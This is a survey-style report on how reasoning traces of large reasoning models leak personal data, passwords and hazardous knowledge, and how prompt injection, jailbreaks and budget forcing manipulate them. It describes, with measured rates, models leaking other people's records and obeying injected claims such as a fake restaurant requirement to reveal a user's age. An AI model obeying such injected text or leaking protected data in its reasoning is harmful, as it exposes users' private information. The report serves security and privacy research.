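# Explicit reasoning in large reasoning models: leakage of information and manipulation of the reasoning

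## What a reasoning trace is and who can see it

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it gives a final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 series brought the approach to wide attention in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a comparable model whose weights anyone can download. As of December 2026, the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work this way.

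Traces help models with mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools. They also add a second text, often much longer than the answer, which the model writes with the same access to the user's data. This creates two security problems. Information that the model withholds from its answer can appear in the trace, where someone may read it. A person who can influence the trace can also change what the model answers or does next.

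### One stream of tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. A reasoning model does the same. After the prompt it writes a marker that opens the reasoning, then the trace, then a closing marker, then the answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write this as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$: the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a prompt $x$ and a context $C$ and returns the thought $T$ and the answer $A$. Token by token, with the context folded into $x$, the probability of a whole reply is

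$$p(T, A \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) \; \prod_{j} p(a_j \mid x, T, a_{<j}).$$

The $T$ in the second product means that every token of the answer depends on the whole trace as well as on the prompt, so a change to the trace can change the answer even when the prompt stays the same. The closing marker is only another token, and the network has no separate place for private text. The model has learned in training to write one sort of text before the marker and another sort after it, but it can fail to keep them separate.

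Agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser or a file editor, alternate between reasoning and using tools many times within one task. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude models, describes how a model reasons, calls a tool, receives the result and reasons again before it answers. Web pages and e-mails written by strangers thus enter the same stream of text as the model's own notes.

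### Why traces grew long

DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first built a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a reward makes the successful attempts more likely. For each question R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs. A simple program then scored each output on two things with equal weight: whether the final answer was correct (it compared mathematical results with the known solution and ran code against test cases) and whether the reasoning sat inside the right tags. The algorithm converted the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$ into an advantage for each output,

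$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

and made outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. That adjustment covers the trace along with the answer, but nothing in the reward depends on what the trace contains. Any reasoning that tends to end in a correct answer gets reinforced, however rambling it is, and long reasoning tended to. Over 10,400 training steps R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and filled up with re-checking and changes of approach.

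DeepSeek deliberately did not score the content of the trace. It had observed that in large training runs models learn to exploit neural networks that grade their text, and it suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would hold the model back. For the released DeepSeek-R1, however, it added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, and in the last 400 training steps it used grading networks on general requests. These networks judged only the final summary for helpfulness, but judged the trace and answer together for harmlessness. Still, a model that has learned to reason mainly by having its answers checked has had little training in leaving things out of its trace.

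A thinking budget is the usual way to control the length of a reasoning trace. It sets the number of tokens a model may or must use for the trace. Google introduced this setting in its models with the Gemini 2.5 series. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts budgets of 128 to 32,768 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts 0 to 24,576, where 0 turns reasoning off. A model may use more or fewer tokens than its budget. Newer models mostly replace the token budget with a coarser setting. Google recommends levels such as low and high from Gemini 3 onwards, OpenAI has an "effort" setting, and Anthropic's current models return an error if a request contains a token budget. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also reject requests to turn reasoning off.

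Whoever runs a model can write directly into its reasoning trace, and the model continues from there. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Leaky Thoughts*, using a technique called budget forcing. When a model was about to stop reasoning early, they replaced its closing marker with a phrase such as "But, wait," and when it reached the budget, they wrote the ending for it.

### Who can read the trace

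Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss models, on their own hardware can read the full trace, because their own machine generates it. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the gpt-oss models write the raw chain of thought to an "analysis" channel and the answer to a "final" channel, while OpenAI's hosted models do not offer the raw text. Open-weight models are also natural subjects for research on traces, which is one reason so many published measurements concern DeepSeek-R1 and its relatives from 2025.

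Customers of hosted models see much less. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the provider chooses what comes back. As of December 2026 the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are nearly the same:

- OpenAI, whose documentation covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, does not expose raw reasoning tokens. A developer can ask for a summary. A request that does not ask for one gets no reasoning text at all.
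- Anthropic rules out the raw chain of thought under every display setting. On current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the default is an empty reasoning block, and a summary comes only on request. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return the summary by default.
- Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, sets out the same arrangement, with only the final output by default and "thought summaries" as an option.

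The companies say little about their reasons in these documents. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, cites "safety" as the reason for showing only summaries, and Anthropic mentions preventing misuse.

The provider's servers still generate the complete trace when it is hidden from the customer. The trace still takes up space in the model's context window, and all three companies charge for its full length. All three also send the client an encrypted copy to return with later requests, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. At Anthropic, a second model receives the whole trace and writes the summary, which is meant to preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. Those ideas may well include private details.

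An operator, the company or person who builds a product on the model, often sits between the provider and the end user. With an open-weight model, the operator's logs can hold every raw trace, and developers or support staff may be able to read them long after the conversation ends. With a hosted model, the logs hold whatever the API returned. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, found a 600-character reasoning signature but no reasoning text in the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

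### Leakage and manipulation

Leakage occurs when protected information leaves through the trace. A hidden leak appears in the trace but not in the final answer, so checking only the answer will miss it. Whether information is protected depends on who receives it. Green and colleagues use contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the proper flow of information within a social setting. For example, a user's medication history may go to a doctor but not to a travel site. The information may come from the prompt or from what the model learned in training, and Wang, Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish prompt-related from model-related privacy.

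Manipulation means influencing the trace and, through it, the model's answer or action. The manipulator may be the user, as in a jailbreak, where a user's input gets the model to do what its safety training forbids. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as data, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the user is often the victim.

A booking assistant shows both risks. Suppose it holds a user's profile, including name, age and health conditions, and has to reserve a table for dinner. The restaurant's form asks for the guest's age. The restaurant doesn't need it, so the assistant should decline to give it, and may well do so. But its trace is likely to record that the user is 41 and that the age is irrelevant, so anyone who can read the trace learns the age. Green and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on this scenario. In one reply, the model used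 a placeholder for the age in its trace, closed the trace and refused to answer. It then started reasoning again inside the answer, wrote that the user's age is 41, and refused a second time.

Now suppose a stranger has added text to the restaurant's web page, claiming that the venue must know the age of every guest. The assistant retrieves the page, uses the claim as a premise in its trace, and concludes that sharing is appropriate. It then reveals the age in its answer, although the user's instructions never changed. A stranger can also use manipulation to leak the trace itself. Green and colleagues found that a simple prompt injection could make a model repeat its reasoning in the answer.

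Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. Goals range from making a model get a sum wrong to making it give detailed instructions for a crime, so two rates are comparable only when the attacks have the same goal and their success is judged in the same way.

Two surveys from 2025 tried to put the attacks in order. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, set aside the risks that arise without any attacker, such as compliance with plainly harmful requests or uneven safety across languages. They then sorted the deliberate attacks into four groups:

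- Attacks on reasoning length make a model reason far too long, which wastes computation, or stop too soon, which produces errors.
- Attacks on answer correctness produce wrong answers, either through errors that the attacker inserts into the reasoning or through a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Prompt injections override the developer's instructions.
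- Jailbreaks extract content that the model's safety rules prohibit.

The survey presents these as groups of objectives, but prompt injection is a method that an attacker can use for any of the other three. One of the survey's own examples under reasoning length is an indirect prompt injection that plants computationally heavy decoy problems. The survey has no separate group for leakage. Wang, Yu and colleagues, who cover papers up to June 2025, organise the field by the property at stake (truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness or privacy). Leakage fits under privacy in this scheme, but attacks on the trace are split across categories, with jailbreaks and backdoors under safety and overthinking under robustness.

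A trace is often not an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, but leakage and manipulation don't require it to be. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used a hint from the prompt without mentioning it in the trace, along with evidence that traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that, in tests on nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the model had often settled on an answer internally before the trace reached it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes for information, one from the prompt through the trace to the answer and one directly from the prompt to the answer.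 Leakage can occur in either case, since a person's age in the trace is readable whether or not it affected the answer. Manipulation requires the trace to affect the answer, but it doesn't have to be the only influence. If changes to the trace reliably change the answer, an attacker can exploit that even when the trace omits much of what else influenced the answer.

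## Private and confidential data from the prompt that reappears in the trace

An assistant that books a table or answers a patient's question usually has personal data in its prompt, such as a profile, a case file or the results of earlier tool calls. Models often copy that data into the reasoning trace even when the answer properly leaves it out.

### When a trace leaks

Under contextual integrity, the theory of privacy behind most of the experiments below, whether a trace leaks depends on who reads it. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of particular settings. Some norms govern which information is appropriate in a setting, and others govern how it may travel onward. The confidentiality rules of medicine and law, which Nissenbaum (2007) gave as examples, are written versions of such norms. The theory describes a flow of information by five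 things:

- the person whom the information concerns
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as the patient's consent

Changing any one of them can turn a proper flow into a violation.

A trace leak occurs when a reasoning trace carries protected information to a recipient who should not receive it under the norms of the setting it came from. Text that nobody reads is not yet an information flow, but most experiments count every appearance of protected data in a trace, whoever might see it. Their figures measure how often a trace contains something that could leak, and they are leak rates only if we assume a particular reader. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that researchers apply contextual integrity to language models without its basic tenets, and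 that they give too little attention to how much results change with the wording of a prompt.

Trace leaks expose data from the prompt, whereas in memorisation a model reproduces personal data from its training. Memorised data is stored in the model's weights, so deleting a record from the prompt does not remove it. Most of the experiments use invented people with invented numbers, which no model could have memorised.

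A leak in the answer is a separate event too, and a reply can contain both. The rates add up as follows:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{answer leaks} + \text{hidden leaks},$$

where a reply that leaks in both places counts as an answer leak.

Three cases test the definition. In the first, only the owner of the data reads the trace. If the diner in the earlier booking example opens the trace and finds their own age there, no privacy norm has been broken, because the information is about the person reading it. The model may have ignored an instruction, but that is a different fault. The conclusion changes if the prompt also contains other people's data, as a family's insurance papers would.

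The second case is a trace kept in a log. A user who shares a profile to book a dinner has not agreed that support staff or contractors may read it months later. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* notes that contextual integrity can explain why people keep a privacy interest in information even after they tell it to a trusted third party. So the trace leaks information when someone reads the log for a purpose outside the original setting. The log usually contains the prompt as well, in which case the trace exposes little more. It exposes the most when the operator redacts prompts but keeps traces, or when traces are shared more widely than prompts (a later section describes credentials found in published logs).

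In the third case, the model infers a secret in its trace from harmless pieces of data. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent preparing an employee's expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. Together these suggest that the employee is looking for a new job, and the report goes to the employee's manager. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a related problem with bare GPS coordinates, which escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. Such data often acquires meaning in a reasoning trace. It makes sense to treat the conclusion as new information with its own norms, even if the agent obtained every piece of data properly.

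### Personal profiles and ignored instructions

Green and colleagues ran the first large test of personal data in traces. They compared 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Eight were large reasoning models, and five were ordinary language models, which they tested with and without a request to think step by step.

The main test used 20 synthetic user profiles with 26 fields each, from name and address to medication and favourite food. Pairing every field with eight scenarios, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment, gave 20 × 26 × 8 = 4,160 items. In each item, someone asked the assistant for one field, and a label recorded whether sharing it was appropriate in that scenario. The model was instructed to use placeholders instead of real values in its trace. GPT-4o-mini then extracted personal data from the trace and the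 answer, and a program compared this data with the profile.

Seven of the eight reasoning models used the placeholders in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5.4%. Real private data appeared in 19% of traces for s1, in 78% for s1.1, and in 49 to 55% for the other six. Both s1 and s1.1 are versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, so the gap between them must come from their later training, not their size. The percentages cover the whole benchmark, including items where the assistant was right to share the field, so they are a better measure of how often the models broke the placeholder rule than of harm.

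Reasoning had mixed effects on the answers. In the profile test, the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B kept inappropriate data out of 95% of its answers, compared with 68% to 92% for the four reasoning models built on it. With reasoning, the rate fell from 98% to 89% for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 64% to 72% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the reasoning models were also better at sharing the data they should share.

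Green and colleagues also ran AgentDAM, a benchmark in which an agent works through simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites for up to ten actions per task. The reasoning versions of the two smallest models leaked less in their actions than the ordinary versions (privacy rose from 73% to 84% and from 78% to 89%). For the larger models, privacy changed by a few points in either direction. The reasoning models' traces were up to six times as long as those of ordinary models asked to think step by step, and contained more private data.

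Data in the trace also reached the answer by accident. On average, 5.6% of answers contained reasoning that belonged in the trace, and for s1 26.4% did. A prompt injection that made models repeat their reasoning revealed, in 24.7% of cases on average, at least one private field that a similar attack on the system prompt did not.

To find out why the models leak, Green and colleagues read and labelled 100 leaking traces and 100 leaking answers themselves. Plain recollection made up 74.8% of the labels for traces: asked for the user's age, the model begins by writing the age down. Another 16.5% were recollections of several fields at once, and in 6.8% the model simply referred to the user by name. (A hundred traces can't produce a figure like 74.8%, so the percentages presumably count labels, of which a trace could have more than one.)

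The leaking answers had more varied causes. The model misjudged the task or its norms in 39.8% of labels, reasoned that the field was less sensitive than others in 15.6%, and trusted whoever was asking in 10.9%. Reasoning spilled into the answer in only 9.4%. Teaching a model better judgement about what to disclose might therefore fix many of the answers but leave most of the traces unchanged.

The copying often seems to serve little purpose. In another test, Green and colleagues changed the format of a phone number or the word for the user's gender inside the trace, and checked which version the answer used. Most models used the version from the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, were the least affected by what their traces contained. Even so, removing the data from the trace afterwards, as the RANA method discussed later does, makes most models less useful.

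Newer models may follow such instructions better. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) also found personal data in traces when the answers contained none, but instructions in the prompt substantially reduced this leakage in the strongest models they tested. Weaker models needed further training.

### Longer reasoning, cleaner answers

Green and colleagues tested whether more reasoning makes answers safer, as it should if reasoning helps a model judge what it may share. They used three of the profiles and three models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. They fixed the length of the traces by budget forcing, with budgets of 0, 175, 350, 700 and 1,050 tokens. Unforced traces averaged 350 tokens.

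As the token budget grew from 175 to 1,050, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces with at least one private item also rose, by 12.35 points. The models became less useful as well. R1-Qwen-14B's score for sharing appropriate information fell by 7.8 points, and R1-Llama-70B's fell by 3.5. The models had grown more reluctant to share anything at all, without necessarily getting better at telling proper requests from improper ones.

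Part of this result follows from the method. Each inserted "But, wait" invites a model to doubt whatever it has just decided. If it had decided to share, doubt pushes it towards refusing. The rise in trace leaks is partly arithmetic. A forced extension keeps everything already written, so a trace that has named the user's age can't become clean again. Suppose that each stretch of reasoning has a probability $q$ of naming a private item, independently of the others. After $n$ stretches the chance that the trace contains at least one is

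$$1-(1-q)^n,$$

which can only go up with $n$. The independence is unrealistic, since most leaks are recollections that tend to come early, and this may be why a sixfold increase in length added only about 12 points. The experiment does establish that cleaner answers are no evidence of cleaner traces.

### Other people's records

In the profile tests, the private data belongs to the user, who may be the only reader. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) instead uses a setting in which the reader clearly has no right to the data. The study centres on Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model intended for uses such as public administration, and compares it with five other open-weight model families.

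The system prompt described a service, such as a hospital's patient portal or a tax office, and contained three synthetic records: the logged-in user's, a target's and a bystander's. A confidentiality rule allowed the model to give personal data only to the person concerned. The user knew the target's name and made ordinary requests of one or two sentences. In some, the user asked directly for the target's social security number and diagnosis. In others, the user gave a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, or asked for a translation, summary or export of the records. Five services, three languages for the rule, six languages for the request and seven kinds of request gave 630 variants. A program checked each trace and answer for identifying details.

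All four families with a reasoning mode produced hidden leaks, in 3 to 49% of complete replies. The table covers the seven models that reason when asked to. The eighth, Apertus 70B, rarely reasoned unless the experimenter wrote the opening marker for it. When the experimenter did, 20% of its replies had hidden leaks.

| Model, reasoning on | Answer leaks (%) | Hidden leaks (%) | Exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
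| Apertus 8B | 79 | 7 | 87 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75 | 13 | 89 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 22 | 65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0 | 49 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Checking only the answers can be misleading, as with Qwen3 8B. With reasoning off, 55% of its replies leaked a protected record. With reasoning on, 65% leaked one in the trace or the answer, but only 42% did so in the answer. The other 23% were hidden leaks, which appear only in the trace (the table gives 22% because each figure is rounded separately). Turning reasoning on therefore reduced leaks in the answers by 13 percentage points but increased the leaks visible to anyone who can read the traces by 10.

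A model can have a low rate of hidden leaks and still disclose the data. Gemma 4 31B has few hidden leaks because it seldom repeats the records anywhere in these replies, whereas Apertus 8B has few because its answers usually disclose the data already. Exposure is therefore a better measure for comparing models, at least where the trace is visible.

Instructing models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any model tested with the instruction, and in Olmo 3 7B Think they rose from 13% to 17%. When asked about the deadline for a form, a question unrelated to anyone's data, that model also restated other people's records in 32% of its replies. When the prompt contained no records, the rate was zero for every model tested.

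Apertus 8B already exposed private data from the prompt in its traces before reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, which the previous section described for DeepSeek-R1, would be a plausible cause. Exposure was 88% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example conversations, and stayed between 87% and 91% through the later stages. The 88% figure is less reliable than the later ones because nearly half of the traces at that stage reached the token limit and were excluded.

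Reasoning can also lead a model to reveal data without stating it. Otroshi Shahreza asked models for values they could work out from a record, such as the age difference between the user and the target, or whether the target had a mental-health diagnosis. Each question came twice, with one detail of the record changed so that the correct answer changed too. A model that guesses will rarely get both right. With reasoning, the share of pairs answered correctly rose from 26% to 91% for Apertus 8B and from 19% to 75% for Qwen3 8B. But Qwen3 8B appeared to become safer with reasoning when asked directly for the underlying data, with leaks falling from 64% to 44%.

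An attacker could learn a good deal about a person's diagnosis from a refusal alone. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. Most of the remaining people without a diagnosis got a plain "no". The model looked up the diagnosis in its trace and then refused more often when it found one.

Reasoning also protects data when a model uses it to check the access rule. In one test, the user claimed to be a person authorised to see the record while logged in under someone else's name. Reasoning cut Gemma 4 12B's disclosures from 84% to 3%, because the model compared the claimed name with the login name, but it raised Apertus 8B's from 31% to 57%. Qwen3 8B disclosed the record in 91% of these cases, rationalising the mismatch in its trace.

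Some interfaces pass earlier reasoning back to the model on the next turn, so a leak hidden in the trace can surface later. Otroshi Shahreza removed the target's record, left only the old trace, and asked the models what they had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. The other models almost never did.

In these tests, a written rule is the model's only safeguard. A real hospital portal should also have access controls that keep other patients' records out of the prompt, so that the trace could not repeat them.

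### Is it the reasoning or the prompt?

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), at the Technical University of Munich, found a much larger effect in *Safer Reasoning Traces*. They put one piece of synthetic personal data into a prompt, asked the model for it, and counted a leak whenever it reappeared in the trace or the answer. They ran 100 trials for each of 11 types of data on six models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3. Mean leakage was 52.3% with a plain question and 86.3% with step-by-step prompting. For e-mail addresses, Llama 3.3's leakage rose from 1% to 100%. Even with step-by-step prompting, credit card and social security numbers leaked in only 55.0% of trials, compared with 98.3% for names, sex, job titles and employers.

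The 34-point increase is probably not due to reasoning alone, because the two conditions also differed in other ways. The plain version asked for the information directly. The step-by-step version asked the model to recall the earlier conversation, explain its thinking, and return a structured object with a list of steps and a field for the final answer. An empty field for the requested value makes a model somewhat more likely to provide it.

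Ahrend and colleagues also varied the token limit, on five models and six of the data types. The table gives the share of runs that leaked at each limit. A limit of 0 means reasoning was off.

| Model | 0 | 138 | 345 | 690 | 1,035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 73.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
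| Qwen3 32B | 45.6% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 48.9% | 56.7% |

Leakage from four of the five models jumps as soon as reasoning is turned on, then stays level or declines slightly. If the amount of reasoning drove the leakage, we would expect it to keep rising. A change of prompt format would produce a single jump, but so would the model recalling the data in the first line of the trace, and the experiment can't separate the two. Leakage from o3 does keep rising, and Ahrend and colleagues attribute this to short limits cutting off its responses.

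Otroshi Shahreza made a cleaner comparison by keeping the request fixed and switching only the reasoning mode. With reasoning on, leaks in the answer fell in Qwen3 8B but rose from 69% to 79% in Apertus 8B. Exposure rose in both models. This evidence suggests that reasoning adds places where data can appear, while its effect on the answer varies by model.

The Munich test is also an example of the first hard case. The simulated user supplies a personal detail and then asks for it back, so the assistant would be disclosing it to the person it describes. Repeating the detail breaks the assistant's rule against restating personal data, but would harm the user only if someone else read the output or the log.

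### Passwords and summaries

Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested models on an unambiguous rule. Their benchmark, PasswordEval, has 500 scenarios, each with a secret and a password. The model must reveal the secret to a user who supplies the password, withhold it from anyone else, and never reveal the password itself. In contextual integrity terms, the password is the transmission principle. A program searches the output for the exact text of the secret and the password.

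In the standard test, the commercial models GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed nothing in their answers to users without the password, though some of them often refused users who did supply it (o4-mini gave the secret to only 82.4% of them). The smaller open-weight models leaked more. Qwen3 4B gave away the password in 36% of its answers to users who did not have it.

The models leaked more in their reasoning traces than in their answers. Qwen3 models wrote passwords and secrets into their reasoning while working out whether the user qualified for access. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never leaked in its answers, but the reasoning summaries that Google's API returned often contained the password. In one example, a user asked for a campfire story and admitted forgetting the password. The summary named both the story and the password, while the answer politely declined to tell the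 story.

Gemini 2.5 is now an old model, but this finding is still relevant because the main providers still offer summaries. A password is likely to remain in the summary because it is central to the decision. Leaking a password is also worse than leaking a single fact, since the reader can use it in the next message to obtain whatever it protects.

Longer reasoning did not reliably make the models better at applying the rule. Reasoning raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy with authorised users from 88.6% to 91.6%, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's overall accuracy by more than seven percentage points and made that model reveal passwords more often. Sam and colleagues suggest leaving the check to an external tool and perhaps giving the model no access to confidential information.

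### Secrets assembled from tool results

In the tests described so far, the secret is in the prompt, where a program can search for it. Qiao and colleagues measured the third hard case, in which the agent assembles the secret itself. Their benchmark has 1,000 synthetic tasks. Each has a sensitive conclusion that no single tool result supports but some combination of two or more does. The user's request is innocent, nobody attacks the agent, and the agent can finish the task without stating the conclusion. The agent chooses among six tools, receives stored results from the ones it chose, and writes its answer. One language model judges whether the conclusion is stated or clearly implied, and a second reviews the verdict. Human reviewers agreed with the verdicts on task completion and leakage in 90.3% of a sample.

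With reasoning off, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Leakage rose with the number of results the agent had to combine, from 78.7% for two to 93.4% for five.

Qiao and colleagues then switched reasoning on for the four models that offered both a reasoning mode and a readable trace, and changed nothing else. The share of answers that leaked data fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but 82.4% of the traces also leaked data. Of the 4,000 replies, 2,855 leaked in both the trace and the answer, 440 only in the trace, 402 only in the answer and 303 in neither. In total, 3,697 replies (92.4%) leaked data, three percentage points more than with reasoning off.

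Hidden leaks occurred in 11% of replies, a smaller share than in several of the models that Otroshi Shahreza tested, mainly because the answers themselves leaked so often. The models' leak rates differed more in the traces than in the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked in 90.4% of traces and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 67.7%, although the leak rates in their answers differed by at most two percentage points. Google returns summaries instead of raw reasoning, so the count for Gemini may miss leaks that the summaries omitted.

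The benchmark is designed to create these situations, so its rates are weak evidence of how often they arise in ordinary use. The difficulty seems to be general, however. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a separate benchmark of workplace agents that answer from retrieved documents, where neither larger models nor deeper reasoning solved the problem. A simple output filter that searches the trace for strings from the prompt could also miss many of the 440 hidden leaks, because the tool results never stated the secret.

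## Hazardous or supposedly erased knowledge that appears in the trace

A trace can also reveal information from the model's training that was never in the prompt. Some of that knowledge is dangerous, such as how to break into a computer network, and some is private or copyrighted. Developers keep it from users mainly through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer reveals particular knowledge. Either method can fail in the trace even when it appears to have worked in the answer. A model may work out the details of a crime in its trace and then refuse to give them, or it may state the supposedly erased fact in its trace and then answer "I don't know."

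People can read their own personal data without harm, but a user who asks for dangerous instructions is the person who should not get them. Refusing the request achieves little if that user can read them in the trace. Hiding the trace helps only as long as nobody can recover it, and a later section discusses how hidden traces can be recovered.

### Harmful traces before safe answers

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored the safety of its traces and answers separately in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They also tested R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. GPT-4o judged each trace and answer with the same instructions. In most of the tests, a text counted as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the harmful request. The table gives the share of safe texts.

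| Test | R1 answers | R1 traces | R1-70B answers | R1-70B traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (breaches of laws and company policies) | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| WildGuard (jailbreaks) | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

The traces were less safe than the answers in every test. These totals don't show how many replies paired a harmful trace with a safe answer, but they do set a minimum, because

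$$\text{unsafe traces} - \text{unsafe answers} = \text{harmful trace only} - \text{harmful answer only}.$$

At least 14.3% of R1's replies to the jailbreaks must therefore have contained harmful content only in the trace. The trace made little difference on the cyberattack test because more than 90% of R1's answers were already unsafe.

Zhou and colleagues found two patterns behind the difference. In the more serious one, the model described methods that would help the user, noticed near the end of its trace that the request was illegal, and refused. In the other, it recognised the problem early and mentioned some related general information while looking for a harmless way to respond. A judge may mark both traces as unsafe, though the second gives the user much less help.

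### Measurements from 2026

R1 is now an old model, and later measurements give much lower rates. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 41,000 prompts each. Two language models rated every trace and answer from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on twenty principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting children. A text counted as harmful if its average rating reached 4 on any principle.

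The traces had a higher mean severity than the answers for all 15 models, but by only 0.002 to 0.028 points on the five-point scale. A harmful trace with a safe answer occurred in 3.05% of replies from DeepMath-Zero-7B, a small open-weight model, in 0.49% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 0.08% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 0.02% from gpt-oss-20b. In six models the reverse, a safe trace with a harmful answer, was more common. For example, GLM-Z1-9B reasoned harmlessly about items for a video game and then gave instructions for real weapons in its answer.

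Li, Hou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found a harmful trace with a safe answer in only 0.06% of its replies, far below the minimum of 14.3% on the jailbreaks in the earlier study. The prompts and the standard of harm explain this difference better than the model does, so the newer figures are not evidence of progress since R1. The newer collection includes many prompts that drew mild replies, and a rating of 4 is a much stricter standard than the presence of any useful information. For the Gemini and Claude models, the judges presumably saw only summaries of the traces.

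*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, on harder prompts, 57% of them unsafe. It labelled 46% of traces and 45% of answers as unsafe. Half of the models tested were copies edited to suppress refusals, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the released versions produce unsafe text.

Their main result is that 14 of 18 guardrail models, which operators use to detect and block harmful text, judged traces less accurately than either prompts or answers. The best on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 84% for traces and 86% for answers. WildGuard's score fell from 86% for prompts to 70% for answers and 60% for traces. An operator who uses an existing filter on traces will therefore often get worse protection than the filter's published scores suggest.

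Some safety studies, such as *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), still label only the final response when judging whether a model refused. Developers can train on the trace directly, as *SAVeR²* (2026) does with a reward that requires harmless reasoning. This report discusses such training later, with the defences.

### Why unlearning misses the trace

Unlearning aims at something stronger than refusal. A developer chooses a forget set, containing the data to remove, and a retain set, containing related data to keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if the forget set had never been part of its training. Most methods approximate this by minimising

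$$\ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell_f$ penalises signs of the forgotten knowledge, $\ell_r$ penalises damage to the rest, and $\gamma$ sets the balance.

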